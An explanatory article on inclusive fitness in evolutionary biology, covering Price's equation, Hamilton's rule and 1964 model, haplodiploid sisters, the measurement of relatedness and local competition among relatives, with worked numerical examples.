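# Inclusive fitness as the quantity organisms are selected to maximize

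## Why does altruism pose a problem for natural selection?

Inclusive fitness is a measure of reproductive success that evolutionary biologists use to explain social behaviour. It includes an individual's effects on the reproduction of its relatives as well as its own reproduction. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced it in 1964 and argued that natural selection shapes organisms to behave as if they were maximizing it. The idea arose from the old puzzle of why many animals help others even when this reduces their own reproduction, a tendency that natural selection would seem bound to remove.

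### Selection as a change in gene frequency

Many genes exist in alternative versions called alleles. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, so an individual may carry a particular allele twice, once or not at all. The frequency of an allele is its share of all the copies of that gene in the population. If 100 animals carry 200 copies of a gene and 120 of them are the same allele, that allele has a frequency of 0.6. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, called change in gene frequency the basic event in biological evolution.

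Natural selection is the part of the change in gene frequencies that comes from differences in fitness, rather than from mutation, migration or chance. Fitness here means an individual's expected number of surviving offspring, so a well-adapted animal has high fitness even if lightning kills it before it breeds. Selection depends on relative fitness, so an individual expected to leave three offspring is favored when others are expected to leave two, but not when they are expected to leave four.

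George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory in London, found a compact way to write all this down. His equation gives the change in a population's average genetic value from one generation to the next:

Δḡ = Cov(w, g) / w̄ + E(w Δg) / w̄

Here g is an individual's genetic value. For a single allele in an animal with two copies of each gene, g is 0, ½ or 1, depending on whether none, one or both of the copies are that allele. For a trait that depends on many genes, g is a weighted sum over those genes. The letter w stands for fitness, a bar marks a population average, E means "the average of", and Δg is the difference between a parent's genetic value and the average value among its offspring. The covariance, Cov(w, g), is the average of the product of w and g minus the product of their averages. It is positive when individuals with high genetic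 values tend to have high fitness.

The second part of the equation, the transmission term, captures any systematic difference between parents and offspring, such as a mutation that destroys the allele. If each copy of a gene has an equal chance of passing into an egg or sperm, this term averages to zero and only the covariance remains.

As an example of the equation, suppose organisms reproduce asexually and carry one copy of each gene, so g is either 1 or 0. Half of them carry an allele and have 3 offspring each, while the other half lack it and have 2. Average fitness is 2.5 and the average of g is 0.5. The average of fitness times g is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the product of the averages is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so the covariance is 0.25. Dividing by the average fitness of 2.5 gives 0.1, so the allele's frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Counting offspring gives the same result, since 100 parents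 leave 250 offspring, of which 150 carry the allele. If mutation destroyed the allele in one in ten of the carriers' offspring, the transmission term would be −0.06 and the frequency would rise only to 0.54.

Price also recommended picturing the covariance as a graph, with fitness plotted against genetic value and the best straight line drawn through the points. Selection changes the gene frequency only if the line slopes, and any change when it is flat is due to chance. This result holds exactly even if the line fits the points badly. Gardner (2020) stresses this in *Price's equation made clear* because some critics have wrongly read the equation as assuming that genes have simple additive effects on fitness.

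The equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of its terms, so it predicts nothing until someone supplies the fitnesses. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but doesn't conclude that the equation is empty, since a newcomer to football needs to know what counts as winning. On this view, the equation defines selection, and predictions have to come from a model of a particular population.

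### Altruism and the sterile worker

In biology, an organism's behaviour is altruistic when it lowers the organism's own fitness and raises the fitness of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines both effects in terms of expected offspring and requires no conscious intention to help, so even a plant can be altruistic. Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, gives the example of a hybrid cotton plant stunted by a particular pair of inherited alleles. The plant leaves no offspring, but it takes no space from members of its parent species.

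Gains and losses have to be counted over a whole lifetime, so an animal that gives up food today and gets more back next week has lost nothing overall. The philosopher Birch (2017), in *The philosophy of social evolution part 2*, therefore distinguishes such exchanges from true altruism, although biologists often call them "reciprocal altruism".

The worker castes of social insects are the classic case of altruism. A honey bee worker gathers pollen, turns it into food for her mother's larvae and typically has no offspring of her own. Neither future favours nor a good reputation can explain how such extreme helping evolved (Clavien and Chapuisat 2012, *Altruism*).

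In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin wrote that sterile insects posed a difficulty that "at first appeared to me insuperable, and actually fatal to my whole theory" (quoted from Darwin Online's text, which shows variants across editions). His worry differed somewhat from the modern one. He thought sterility itself was only a preliminary difficulty, because he saw no great obstacle to selection producing members that worked and did not breed if the community profited from them. He was more troubled that worker ants differ so much from their parents in instinct, in the shape of the thorax, and in lacking wings and sometimes eyes. A sterile ant cannot pass on an improvement, so it was hard to see how improvements could accumulate. The problem was worse in species with two or three distinct castes of worker.

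Darwin's answer was that selection can act on the family as well as on the individual. In the text on Darwin Online, he compared the case to plant and cattle breeding. Cooking destroys a well-flavoured vegetable, but the gardener sows seed of the same stock and expects nearly the same variety. A breeder could likewise produce long-horned oxen by watching which bulls and cows had long-horned offspring, though oxen never breed. In the same way, fertile ants that happened to produce useful sterile workers would flourish and pass on the tendency to produce them. Darwin was right that a sterile animal's traits persist through relatives that breed, but he gave no measure of how much those relatives must gain. Without one, nobody could tell which sacrifices selection would favour.

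### Why a benefit to the group is not enough

For much of the following century, many biologists overlooked the problem. They assumed, as Gardner recounts, that whatever helped the group or the species would evolve even at the individual's expense. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, Hamilton (1963) urged caution about this assumption until someone supported it with a mathematical model. He cited the geneticist Sewall Wright, who had shown that an advantage shared by a whole group cannot affect selection within that group.

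Price's equation makes Wright's point easy to check. Suppose that half of a large population carries an allele for helping, and that everyone would have 3 offspring if nobody helped. Each helper gives up 1 offspring and adds 2 to the total of others, spread evenly over the whole population regardless of who carries the allele. Every individual then gains 1 on average from this help, so helpers end with 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 offspring and the rest with 3 + 1 = 4. The covariance between fitness and the helping allele is −0.25 and average fitness is 3.5, so the allele's frequency falls from 0.5 to about 0.43, and it will keep falling. Yet the population as a whole is better off with the helpers, since average fitness would be only 3 without them.

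In 1932 J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of mathematical genetics, tried to solve this problem by imagining a population divided into small tribes, in which tribes with more altruists grew faster. Hamilton replied that the number of altruists might rise for a while, but their share of each tribe would fall from the start, so their number would eventually fall too. The only way he could see to prevent this was for the tribes to re-form periodically in a way that brought the altruists back together.

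The allele can spread if helpers direct all their help to other carriers. With the same costs and benefits as before, helpers now have 3 − 1 + 2 = 4 offspring and the rest have 3, so the allele's frequency rises from 0.5 to about 0.57. Only the recipients of the help have changed. In nature, help most often reaches other carriers by going to relatives.

### Saving relatives

R. A. Fisher, another founder of mathematical genetics, reached part of this conclusion in 1930 while considering caterpillars that taste bad. A bird has to attack a caterpillar to learn that it is distasteful, and the caterpillar usually dies. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, quotes Fisher's solution that where caterpillars live in broods, those the bird later avoids are probably the victim's siblings. Fisher valued protecting a sibling half as much as protecting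 the individual itself, but noted that the protection extends to the whole brood. Hamilton thought this was probably the earliest precise statement of the principle for a particular case, though he added that Fisher seemed not to have considered that selection might also work through more distant relatives.

According to a well-known story, Haldane did some sums on the back of an envelope in a London pub in the 1950s and announced that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. The story comes from John Maynard Smith, then Haldane's student, and Birch notes that others have disputed it. In a recorded interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith could not remember whether the number of cousins was eight or ten.

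In 1955, Haldane published a thought experiment about a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning. On average, one rescuer drowns for every ten children saved, so the net change in copies of the gene depends on how many of those ten children carry it.

| Child rescued | Chance that the child carries the gene | Copies saved for each one lost |
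|---|---|---|
| Own child, brother or sister | 1/2 | 5 |
| Grandchild or nephew | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 1.25 |
| First cousin once removed | 1/16 | 0.625 |

Haldane gave the first two results as numbers. As the remaining rows show, he called the effect for a first cousin very slight and said that for a cousin once removed, the population was more likely to lose the gene than to gain it.

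Haldane observed that nobody on a riverbank has time to work out degrees of kinship, and that Palaeolithic people did not do so either. He therefore supposed that such a gene could spread only in small populations, where most children in danger would be near relatives anyway, or in a beehive or ants' nest. The geneticist Felsenstein points out a flaw in this reasoning in *Haldane on kin selection, 1955*. If everyone in a small population is equally related and the rescuer saves a random member, the gene gains no advantage over its rivals within that population, and the risk to the rescuer lowers its frequency. The gene could spread only if the population as a whole then contributed more to the species, which makes Haldane's case closer to group selection.

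Hamilton removed both of Haldane's restrictions, the rare gene and the small population. For altruism to evolve, as Birch summarizes it, the benefits must fall on recipients more likely than average to carry the genes for it. In Hamilton's account, an allele for altruism spreads if the net effect of the behaviour is to add to the gene pool a set of genes in which that allele is more concentrated than in the pool as a whole. The gain to a sibling must be more than twice the altruist's loss, and the gain to a half-sibling more than four times.

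Biologists now call this condition Hamilton's rule, rb > c. Selection favours a social behaviour when the recipient's gain in fitness (the benefit, b), multiplied by relatedness (r), exceeds the actor's loss in fitness (the cost, c). Relatedness is a statistical measure of how far recipients share the actors' genetic differences from the population average. In simple cases it is ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for first cousins. Haldane's rescuer has c = 0.1 and b = 1, so selection favours saving a first cousin (rb = 0.125) but not a first cousin once removed (rb = 0.0625).

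### Two different claims

Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which an allele for some behaviour becomes more common. Hamilton also claimed that selection leads organisms to behave as if they were maximizing their inclusive fitness. An organism's inclusive fitness is roughly its own reproduction, excluding the effects of its neighbours' help or harm, plus its effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by relatedness. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* lists the rule and the claim about organisms as separate results of his work, but other discussions often conflate them.

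An allele can spread steadily while the average number of offspring falls. In the example of help spread evenly over a population, the allele for not helping becomes more common in every generation, as the Price equation implies, but the average number of offspring falls from 3.5 towards 3 as the helpers disappear. Anyone who claims that selection maximizes something therefore has to name the quantity and show that selection maximizes it.

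The two claims also cover different spans of time. The rule describes the direction of selection at one moment. Birch calls its most general version a snapshot because r, b and c can all change as the population changes, so a behaviour that selection favours now may lose its advantage later. Calling an organism a maximizer means that nothing else it could have done would have given it higher inclusive fitness.

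An animal's number of offspring depends partly on what its neighbours do to it, which it may be unable to change. Inclusive fitness counts only the effects an individual causes, so the individual can in principle control it, as *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* argues. That makes inclusive fitness a reasonable candidate for what organisms appear to maximize. The claim is only that selection leaves behind animals that behave as if they were maximizing it; a bee need not calculate relatedness. Whether selection does so depends on which alternatives mutation supplies and which equilibrium selection reaches, and the condition rb > c does not determine either.

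## What did Hamilton claim in 1964?

In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) claimed that species following his model should tend to evolve so that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness", a term the paper introduced. He had first published his rule in a 1963 letter to *The American Naturalist*, which stated the condition for altruism to spread but barely sketched the genetics behind it. The 1964 paper supplied a full mathematical model.

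### The model

The organisms in Hamilton's model all breed once, at the end of a fixed period, so generations never overlap. They carry two copies of each gene and mate at random. Each individual starts with one basic unit of reproduction, which would keep the population constant if nobody had more or less. Its fitness, a, is then

a = 1 + δa + e

where δa is the effect of the individual's own genotype on its fitness and e is the sum of the effects that its neighbours have on it. Effects simply add up, and the size of each depends only on the genotype of the actor. Hamilton admitted that this was often unrealistic for competition. It might hold for some kinds of stealthy theft, but animals that meet over food usually divide it according to their strength.

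Hamilton weighted the effects on relatives by Sewall Wright's coefficient of relationship. This is the expected fraction of a relative's genes that are identical by descent with the actor's, meaning that both inherited copies of the same ancestral gene. Full siblings have a ¼ chance of sharing both copies of a gene by descent and a ½ chance of sharing one, so their coefficient is ¼ + ½ × ½ = ½. The coefficient can be calculated from a pedigree alone, but it is exact only for genes that are not under selection. Hamilton accepted it as a good approximation when selection is slow. He also excluded new mutations, since an animal's relatives may not yet carry them.

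The obvious way to proceed would be to calculate e for every genotype, but that requires the probable genotypes of all the neighbours, and the formula becomes unwieldy. Hamilton instead credited each effect to the individual that caused it, a step that Frank considers the key to his approach. He then divided each effect in two. If an animal adds 3 offspring to its sister's total, half of that gain goes to copies of the animal's own genes. The other half goes to genes that are, on average, a random sample of the population's. Hamilton called the total of the first kind, including the animal's effect on itself, the inclusive fitness effect, and the total of the second kind the diluting effect. The change in an allele's frequency, p, over one generation is then

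Δp = p (R − R̄) / (R̄ + S̄)

Here R is the average inclusive fitness of the allele's carriers (those with two copies count twice), R̄ is the average for the whole population, and S̄ is the average diluting effect. An allele becomes more common exactly when its carriers have above-average inclusive fitness. The diluting effect affects only how fast the allele's frequency changes. An allele that benefits its carriers' siblings, for example, spreads half as fast as one that gives the same benefit to the carriers themselves.

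### Stripping and adding

Hamilton also defined inclusive fitness in words. He began with an individual's personal fitness, measured by the adult offspring it actually produces. He removed the effects of the social environment, both help and harm. He then added the individual's own effects on its neighbours' fitness, each multiplied by the coefficient of relationship. Harmful effects are negative, and effects on unrelated neighbours count as zero.

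Suppose a female expects to raise 5 offspring, 2 of them only because an aunt helps her. She also helps her sister and half-brother, and takes food from a cousin.

| Step | Change in offspring | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring she raises | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Remove those due to her aunt's help | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Add her sister's gain | +3 | ½ | 4.5 |
| Add her half-brother's gain | +1 | ¼ | 4.75 |
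| Add her cousin's loss | −2 | ⅛ | 4.5 |

Her inclusive fitness is 4.5. The 2 offspring she has because of her aunt count instead towards the aunt's inclusive fitness, with a weight of ¼.

The 3 offspring left after stripping already include the costs and gains of her own behaviour. Suppose that helping costs her 1.5 offspring and the stolen food gains her 0.5. Without any social behaviour she would have had 4, so helping and stealing together lower her own reproduction by 1 but raise her inclusive fitness by 0.5. Each behaviour would also raise her inclusive fitness by 0.25 on its own, since helping brings 1.75 in weighted benefits at a cost of 1.5, and stealing gains her 0.5 at a weighted cost of 0.25.

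The same arithmetic limits selfishness. An animal gains by taking from a relative only if it can use more than a fraction r of what the relative loses. In Hamilton's model, an animal therefore takes from a full sibling when it can use more than half of what the sibling loses, and from a half-sibling when it can use more than a quarter.

### From averages to individuals

Earlier mathematicians had proved that selection never lowers a population's average fitness if genotypes have fixed fitnesses and affect only their own carriers. Hamilton adapted a short proof by J. F. C. Kingman to show that average inclusive fitness never falls either, provided that the average diluting effect is not negative. This condition always holds if individuals help their neighbours and never harm them, however much this lowers their own fitness.

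Average inclusive fitness can rise while the average number of offspring falls, as in the earlier example of help spread evenly over the population. Relatedness to a random member of a large population is zero, so a helper's inclusive fitness is 3 − 1 = 2 and everyone else's is 3. When half the population helps, the average is 2.5, and it rises towards 3 as helpers disappear.

The result is weaker for harmful behaviour. A negative diluting effect shrinks the denominator of the equation above, so gene frequencies change in larger steps and may overshoot the point where average inclusive fitness is highest. For such cases Hamilton claimed only that each step is roughly in the direction of a local maximum. He gave no example in which the average falls, as van Veelen, Allen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inclusive Fitness*, so his paper leaves open whether the condition is necessary.

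All of this concerns averages, as Hamilton said. He extended the idea to individuals in one paragraph, by analogy. Biologists already asked whether a trait served an animal's personal fitness, and he proposed that they could ask in the same way whether it served the animal's inclusive fitness. He had argued mathematically that average inclusive fitness rises, but he assumed that individuals would therefore come to behave as maximizers.

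Van Veelen and colleagues describe two situations in which the assumption fails. In the first, individuals with two different alleles have the highest inclusive fitness. Suppose theirs is 1.2 and individuals with two identical alleles have 1. The average is highest, at 1.1, when both alleles are equally common, and selection moves the population to that point. But random mating then gives half the population two identical alleles in every generation, so half of all individuals have an inclusive fitness of 1 instead of the maximum of 1.2.

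In the second situation, individuals with two different alleles do worst. Suppose AA individuals have a fitness of 1.1, BB individuals 1.2, and AB individuals 0.9. In a population made up entirely of A, a rare B allele is almost always paired with an A, so selection removes it. The population's mean fitness stays at 1.1, although a population made up entirely of B would have 1.2.

*Hamilton's missing link* (2007) shows that the step to individuals does follow if individuals with two different alleles have an inclusive fitness between those of the two types with identical alleles. This condition removes the difficult cases that made the theorem about averages interesting, and one could simply compare the types with identical alleles. It substantially restricts the genetics, and Hamilton's first paper does not impose it.

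### From the model to real animals

Many animals breed repeatedly and live alongside their parents and offspring, contrary to the model's assumptions. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, argued that the principle should extend to these animals because, in every sexual species, more distant relatives are less likely to share a gene. He thought someone could build a matching model for continuous reproduction, but conceded that full confidence would require a more comprehensive mathematical argument. He offered what he called a "generalized unrigorous statement", that in each kind of situation an animal will seem to value its neighbours' fitness against its own according to how closely they are related to it.

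Hamilton's second principle was that selection should favour telling relatives from strangers where this prevents animals from wasting help on strangers. He cited Niko Tinbergen's observation that herring gulls accept strange chicks for the first two or three days after hatching but drive them away by the end of the first week, when chicks can walk and a neighbour's might wander into the nest. Among tropical terns, sooties nest on the ground and learn to recognize their young within four days, while noddies nest in trees and never learn to recognize theirs. Hamilton also reported cases that fit the principle poorly, such as emperor penguins that are eager to foster a stranger's chick after losing their own.

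### The sisters of ants, bees and wasps

The most famous argument in the second paper concerns the Hymenoptera, the insect order that includes ants, bees and wasps. Females develop from fertilized eggs and have two sets of chromosomes, while males develop from unfertilized eggs and have one. A father therefore passes the same genes to all his daughters. If a queen mates with only one male, her daughters share all the genes they got from their father and, on average, half of those they got from their mother. The relatedness between sisters is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, but a mother's relatedness to her daughter is only ½.

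Other things being equal, a female should therefore prefer raising an extra sister to raising a daughter. Hamilton suggested that this explained why social life had arisen several times in the order and why the workers are always female, since males are not so closely related to their siblings. Termites also fitted this explanation, because both sexes have two sets of chromosomes and both work. Hamilton also noted that a female is related to her son by ½ but to her brother by only ¼, so workers should be less willing to give up laying male eggs. Workers in many species do lay eggs.

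Multiple mating was harder to explain. If a queen mates with n males who father equal numbers of daughters, the average relatedness between those daughters is ¼ + 1/(2n). With two mates, raising sisters no longer has an advantage over raising daughters, and honey bee queens were thought to have about eight, which gives a relatedness of roughly 0.31. Hamilton suggested that multiple mating might have evolved after a specialized worker caste, when a worker that tried to breed would have had little chance of success. He described the existing evidence as somewhat contrary on certain points.

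Robert Trivers and Hope Hare found a more basic difficulty in 1976. A worker who helps her mother raise equal numbers of both sexes is related to sisters by ¾ and to brothers by ¼. The average is ½, so she gains nothing over raising her own offspring. Workers could favour sisters, but males would then become scarce in the population, and each could expect more matings. At three females to every male, a brother is as valuable to a worker as a sister or an offspring of her own, and the advantage seems to vanish again. Many biologists then dismissed the ¾ argument as misleading.

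Rautiala, Helanterä and Puurtinen (2019), in *Extended haplodiploidy hypothesis*, consider that verdict premature. In a population of constant size, each female must leave 2 offspring on average if the sexes are equally common, but only 4/3 if there are three females to every male. A worker in the female-biased population therefore gives up less by not breeding. She needs to raise more than 4/3 siblings to do better than she would by breeding, whereas a female in an ordinary two-parent system with equal sexes needs to raise more than 2. da Silva (2022), in *Gene dynamics of haplodiploidy favor eusociality in the Hymenoptera*, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way but still describes the question as unresolved.

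A relatedness of ¾ between sisters is neither sufficient nor necessary for insect societies to evolve. *Male survivorship and the evolution of eusociality in partially bivoltine sweat bees* notes that most Hymenoptera are solitary, and *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* places about half of the 10 to 20 origins of such societies in diploid species. Where parents mate for life, an animal is related to a full sibling by ½, the same as to its own offspring, so helping can evolve if it is slightly more productive than breeding. The dispute is therefore about the values of r, b and c in one group of insects, and its outcome would not refute Hamilton's rule.

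### Why the derivation was not accepted

Biologists widely adopted the idea of inclusive fitness but never generally accepted the original derivation as rigorous. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, grants that the notation of the first paper is difficult but does not think that flaws in the argument were the main cause. Hamilton had claimed a maximization principle for a more complicated model than the one to which R. A. Fisher applied his "fundamental theorem" of natural selection in 1930. Biologists did not agree on what Fisher's theorem meant, or that it was true, until after 1989. Grafen thinks Hamilton's result was bound to remain unsettled until they did.

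Van Veelen and colleagues dispute this connection. They argue that Hamilton generalized the results of Kingman and others on average fitness, which differ from Fisher's theorem, and that his papers never refer to the theorem. The last point is not quite right, since the second paper mentions the theorem as an example of a principle whose clarity had outweighed its lack of rigour. But the proof in the first paper does follow Kingman, so they appear to be right about the proof's mathematical origins.

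Both sides agree that Hamilton did not show that individuals end up maximizing their inclusive fitness. In Grafen's account, Hamilton had essentially shown that genes correlated with inclusive fitness increase in frequency, and Grafen set out to supply the missing step. He names two obstacles. The first is the case in which individuals with two different alleles do best. The second is that mathematicians took the principle to mean that some property of the population must increase over time, while biologists wanted to know whether an individual could do better by behaving differently. Hamilton's own theorem about a rising average encouraged the mathematicians' reading.

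## What does relatedness measure?

Inclusive fitness weights every effect on another individual by relatedness (r), so an error in r changes the total. Hamilton took his coefficient from Wright, but biologists have since replaced it with a more general measure of how much recipients share the actors' genetic differences from the population average.

Only genes that vary between individuals matter to selection, because an allele that everyone carries cannot become more common. Relatedness is therefore different from the share of DNA that two animals have in common. Any two people have the same DNA at about 99.9% of positions, yet strangers have a relatedness of roughly zero. In *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection*, Dawkins (1979) lists as one of the most common errors the idea that selection should favour universal altruism because members of a species share most of their genes.

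### A population of pairs

Suppose that organisms carry one copy of each gene and live in pairs, and that each can help only its partner. Half of the organisms carry an allele for altruism. Both partners carry it in 37.5% of pairs, only one does in 25%, and neither does in 37.5%.

In 800 such pairs there are 800 carriers, and 600 of them (75%) live with another carrier. Of the 800 non-carriers, 200 (25%) live with a carrier. Relatedness is the difference between these two proportions, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

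The general formula is

r = Cov(g, g′) / Var(g)

where g is an individual's genetic value, g′ is its partner's, and the variance, Var(g), is the covariance of g with itself. In the pair population, the average of g times g′ is 0.375 and the product of their averages is 0.25, so the covariance is 0.125. The variance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and r is again 0.5. This ratio is the slope of the best straight line on a graph of partners' genetic values against individuals' own.

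The same relatedness can go with very different chances of having a carrier as a partner:

| Allele frequency | Carriers with a carrier partner | Non-carriers with a carrier partner | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 5% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 45% | 0.5 |

If p is the allele's frequency, a carrier's partner is a carrier with probability r + (1 − r)p. When r is one half, this probability is (1 + p)/2, so more than half of carriers have a carrier partner. Partners can also share the allele often when they pair at random and r is zero. If p were 0.9, for example, 90% of carriers would have a carrier partner, but so would 90% of non-carriers.

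### From pedigrees to regression

In his 1963 letter, Hamilton described the right measure as a regression coefficient, a slope of this kind, but in 1964 he used Wright's coefficient as an approximation to it. According to Frank, Hamilton established the regression measure in 1970 with the help of Price's equation. He noted that it was exact only for the particular models in that paper, but expected it to hold at least approximately under many other assumptions.

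A slope is the right weight because, by Price's equation, an extra offspring changes the population's average genetic value in proportion to how far its parent differs from that average. In the pair population, a carrier is 0.5 above the average. Its partner is 0.5 above with probability 75% and 0.5 below with probability 25%, so the partner is 0.25 above on average. An extra offspring for the partner therefore raises the allele's frequency half as much, on average, as one for the carrier. When the allele's frequency is 0.9, a carrier is 0.1 above the average and its partner is 0.05 above on average, so the ratio is still one half.

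In a 1985 paper, *A geometric view of relatedness*, Grafen turned this into a picture. Mark three points on a line: the average genetic value of the population, of the actors, and of the recipients. Relatedness is the position of the recipients' average as a fraction of the distance from the population's average to the actors':

r = (recipients' average − population average) / (actors' average − population average)

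If only carriers help, the average genetic values in the pair population are 0.5 for the population, 1 for the actors and 0.75 for the recipients. At an allele frequency of 0.9, they are 0.9, 1 and 0.95. In both cases the recipients' average is halfway between the population's and the actors'. An ordinary regression fitted to the actors alone could not estimate a slope here, because all the actors have the same genetic value. Grafen's line must also pass through the population average, which gives it the second point needed to determine a slope.

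### When a pedigree is enough

To measure r directly for a social behaviour, a biologist would need the genotypes of everyone involved and the size of every effect. As Grafen says, this information is rarely available outside computer simulations. A pedigree is much easier to obtain.

A pedigree can be enough because, as in Hamilton's 1964 model, a fraction r of a relative's genes are copies of the actor's and the rest are a random sample of the population's. The random part matches the population on average, so the relative is expected to differ from the population average by r times as much as the actor does. Suppose the pairs above are siblings, and each inherits its single copy of the gene at random from one of two unrelated parents. Half the time both inherit from the same parent, and otherwise the partner's copy is a random draw from the population. A carrier's partner then carries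 the allele with probability ½ + ½p, which gives every figure in the table.

Calculating relatedness from ancestry works well for close relatives in a population with little inbreeding and weak selection. It also gives a single value for all genes with the same pattern of inheritance, whereas relatedness measured from genotypes can differ from one gene to the next. Strong selection makes it inaccurate, because ancestry alone cannot predict genetic similarity once selection has changed the gene frequencies. For example, if half of the mixed pairs died before any helping began, 86% of the surviving carriers would have a carrier partner, compared with 14% of the surviving non-carriers. Relatedness would be about 0.71, although every pair would still consist of siblings.

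Inbreeding causes a deeper problem. Identity by descent can be calculated only after choosing some past generation whose members count as unrelated. Jon Seger pointed out in 1981 that if this generation is far enough back, all living members of the species descend from one common ancestor and every pair has a relatedness of 1. Choosing a recent generation avoids this result for siblings or cousins in an outbred population, but no generation is a sensible choice for neighbours linked by many weak ties over many generations. Grafen concludes that identity by descent cannot be the fundamental concept. The regression definition avoids the problem because it compares individuals with the present population.

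The regression formula for relatedness is sometimes undefined. Grafen imagines animals that help a red-headed sibling if they have one and any sibling otherwise. If every animal does this, the red-hair allele is as common among the actors as in the whole population, but more common among the recipients, and the formula divides by zero. Grafen doesn't think this matters much in practice. It cannot happen with an allele that simply makes its carriers help more, because the actors then always have more copies of it than average.

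### Similarity without kinship

The regression formula has no term for kinship. In a 1975 passage that Frank quotes, Hamilton called kinship "just one way of getting positive regression" and said that altruism needed the regression. He argued that it made no difference whether altruists settled together because they were related, because they recognized one another, or because the gene for altruism also affected their choice of habitat.

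Dawkins illustrates the last possibility with a gene that might make animals prefer a certain habitat and also share food with others of their species that they meet. Carriers would gather in the same places and so feed mostly each other. He also describes the "green beard effect", in which a gene gives its carriers a green beard and a tendency to help anyone else who has one. If carriers helped only each other, r would be 1 for that gene, even if the rest of their genes were no more alike than those of strangers. In *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, Birch and Okasha (2015) include the movement of genes between microbial cells among the possible sources of genetic similarity, but they consider kinship the most common source in practice.

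Relatedness can be negative when it is defined as a slope rather than as a probability of shared descent. Suppose the allele's frequency is still one half, but 75% of pairs are mixed and the rest are divided equally between the two matching kinds. Carriers then have a carrier partner 25% of the time and non-carriers have one 75% of the time, so r is −0.5. Selection could now favour spite, which is behaviour that lowers the fitness of both actor and recipient, because the harm falls mainly on carriers of the rival allele. If an actor loses 1 offspring by reducing its partner's offspring by 3, then c = 1 and b = −3, so rb is 1.5, which is greater than c.

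Relatedness to a random other member of a finite population is always negative. If an individual's genetic value is above the population average, the others' values must on average be below it. In a population of n individuals, r = −1/(n − 1), which is −0.25 among 5 individuals and about −0.001 among 1,000. Spite towards random victims can therefore evolve only in very small populations or when it does enormous damage while barely reducing the spiteful animal's own fitness. Otherwise, spiteful animals would have to single out victims less genetically similar to themselves than average.

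### Estimating relatedness from genetic markers

Field biologists seldom know which genes affect helping, so they usually estimate relatedness from genetic markers, stretches of DNA that vary between individuals and have no known effect on the behaviour. This works only if kinship produces the same expected similarity at the markers as at the unknown genes.

David Queller and Keith Goodnight published a widely used method for estimating relatedness in 1989. It compares the frequency of an animal's marker alleles in the animal itself and in its social partners with their frequency in the population. If these alleles have an average frequency of 0.2 in the population, 0.6 in the animals under study and 0.4 in their partners, the estimate is (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.5. A single pair or a single marker gives a very noisy result, so the method adds up the differences over many animals and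 markers before dividing. It also leaves an animal's own group out of the population frequency, because including relatives would bias the estimate downwards.

Biologists can now compare thousands of single-letter differences across the genome, or look for long stretches of DNA that two animals inherited from a recent common ancestor. These methods can detect differences in relatedness that a pedigree misses. Full siblings have an expected relatedness of ½, but some pairs share more of their parents' DNA than others because inheritance is partly random. Even a precise average over the whole genome would not reveal a green-beard gene, however, because such a gene makes its carriers alike only at that gene and its close neighbours on the chromosome.

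Every estimate of relatedness also depends on the population used for comparison. If the alleles in the example had a frequency of 0.2 in the species but 0.4 in the local area, the partners' relatedness would be 0.5 relative to the species and zero relative to the local area. The choice of population affects predictions about altruism when animals compete mainly with their neighbours.

### When relatives compete

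In 1964, Hamilton suggested that helping should be most common in what he called viscous populations, in which animals stay near their birthplace and so live among relatives. But relatives that live together also compete for the same food and nest sites. Taylor (1992) points out that Hamilton had recognized this difficulty and by 1971 described one such population structure as "rather hostile to altruism".

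David Sloan Wilson and colleagues simulated a viscous population on a grid and found that the two effects seemed to balance exactly. Taylor's *Altruism in viscous populations* (1992) proved the same result for a population divided into patches. In its simplest model, N asexual females breed on each patch, have many young and die. A fraction s of the young stay, and the rest disperse to distant patches where they have no relatives. The young on each patch then compete for its N breeding places. A helper gives up c young and adds b young to the patch's total, spread evenly over all N females, including herself.

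Let R be a female's average relatedness to the young born on her patch, including her own. Two young chosen at random have the same mother with probability 1/N, and are then genetically identical. Otherwise, both mothers were born on the patch with probability s², and their relatedness is again R. This gives

R = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N) s²R

With five females per patch and half of the young staying, R is 0.25.

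Suppose a helper gives up 1 young and adds 5 to the patch. Weighted by relatedness, the benefit is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, so before competition is counted she gains 0.25 more than she gives up. The patch now has 4 extra young. Two of them stay and take breeding places from 2 others, of which 1 on average was born on the patch. The helper's relatedness to that one is 0.25, so competition cancels the gain and the total effect is zero.

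The helper also receives a fifth of the benefit herself, so in this example she has exactly as many young as she would have had without helping. That is the threshold in general, since selection favours helping only if b/N > c. The number of young that stay makes no difference:

| Share of young that stay | R | b/c needed if local competition is ignored | b/c needed in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5 | 5 |
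| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 5 |

The gain from helping a neighbour produce more young is exactly cancelled by the loss from added competition, so helping adds nothing to the helper's inclusive fitness. A female's relatedness to a neighbour's young is s²R, because the two females are related only if both were born on the patch. An extra young stays on the patch with probability s, and the competitor it displaces is a native with probability s, so the expected loss is also s²R. Taylor found the same threshold for species with two copies of each gene and for the genetic system of ants, bees and wasps.

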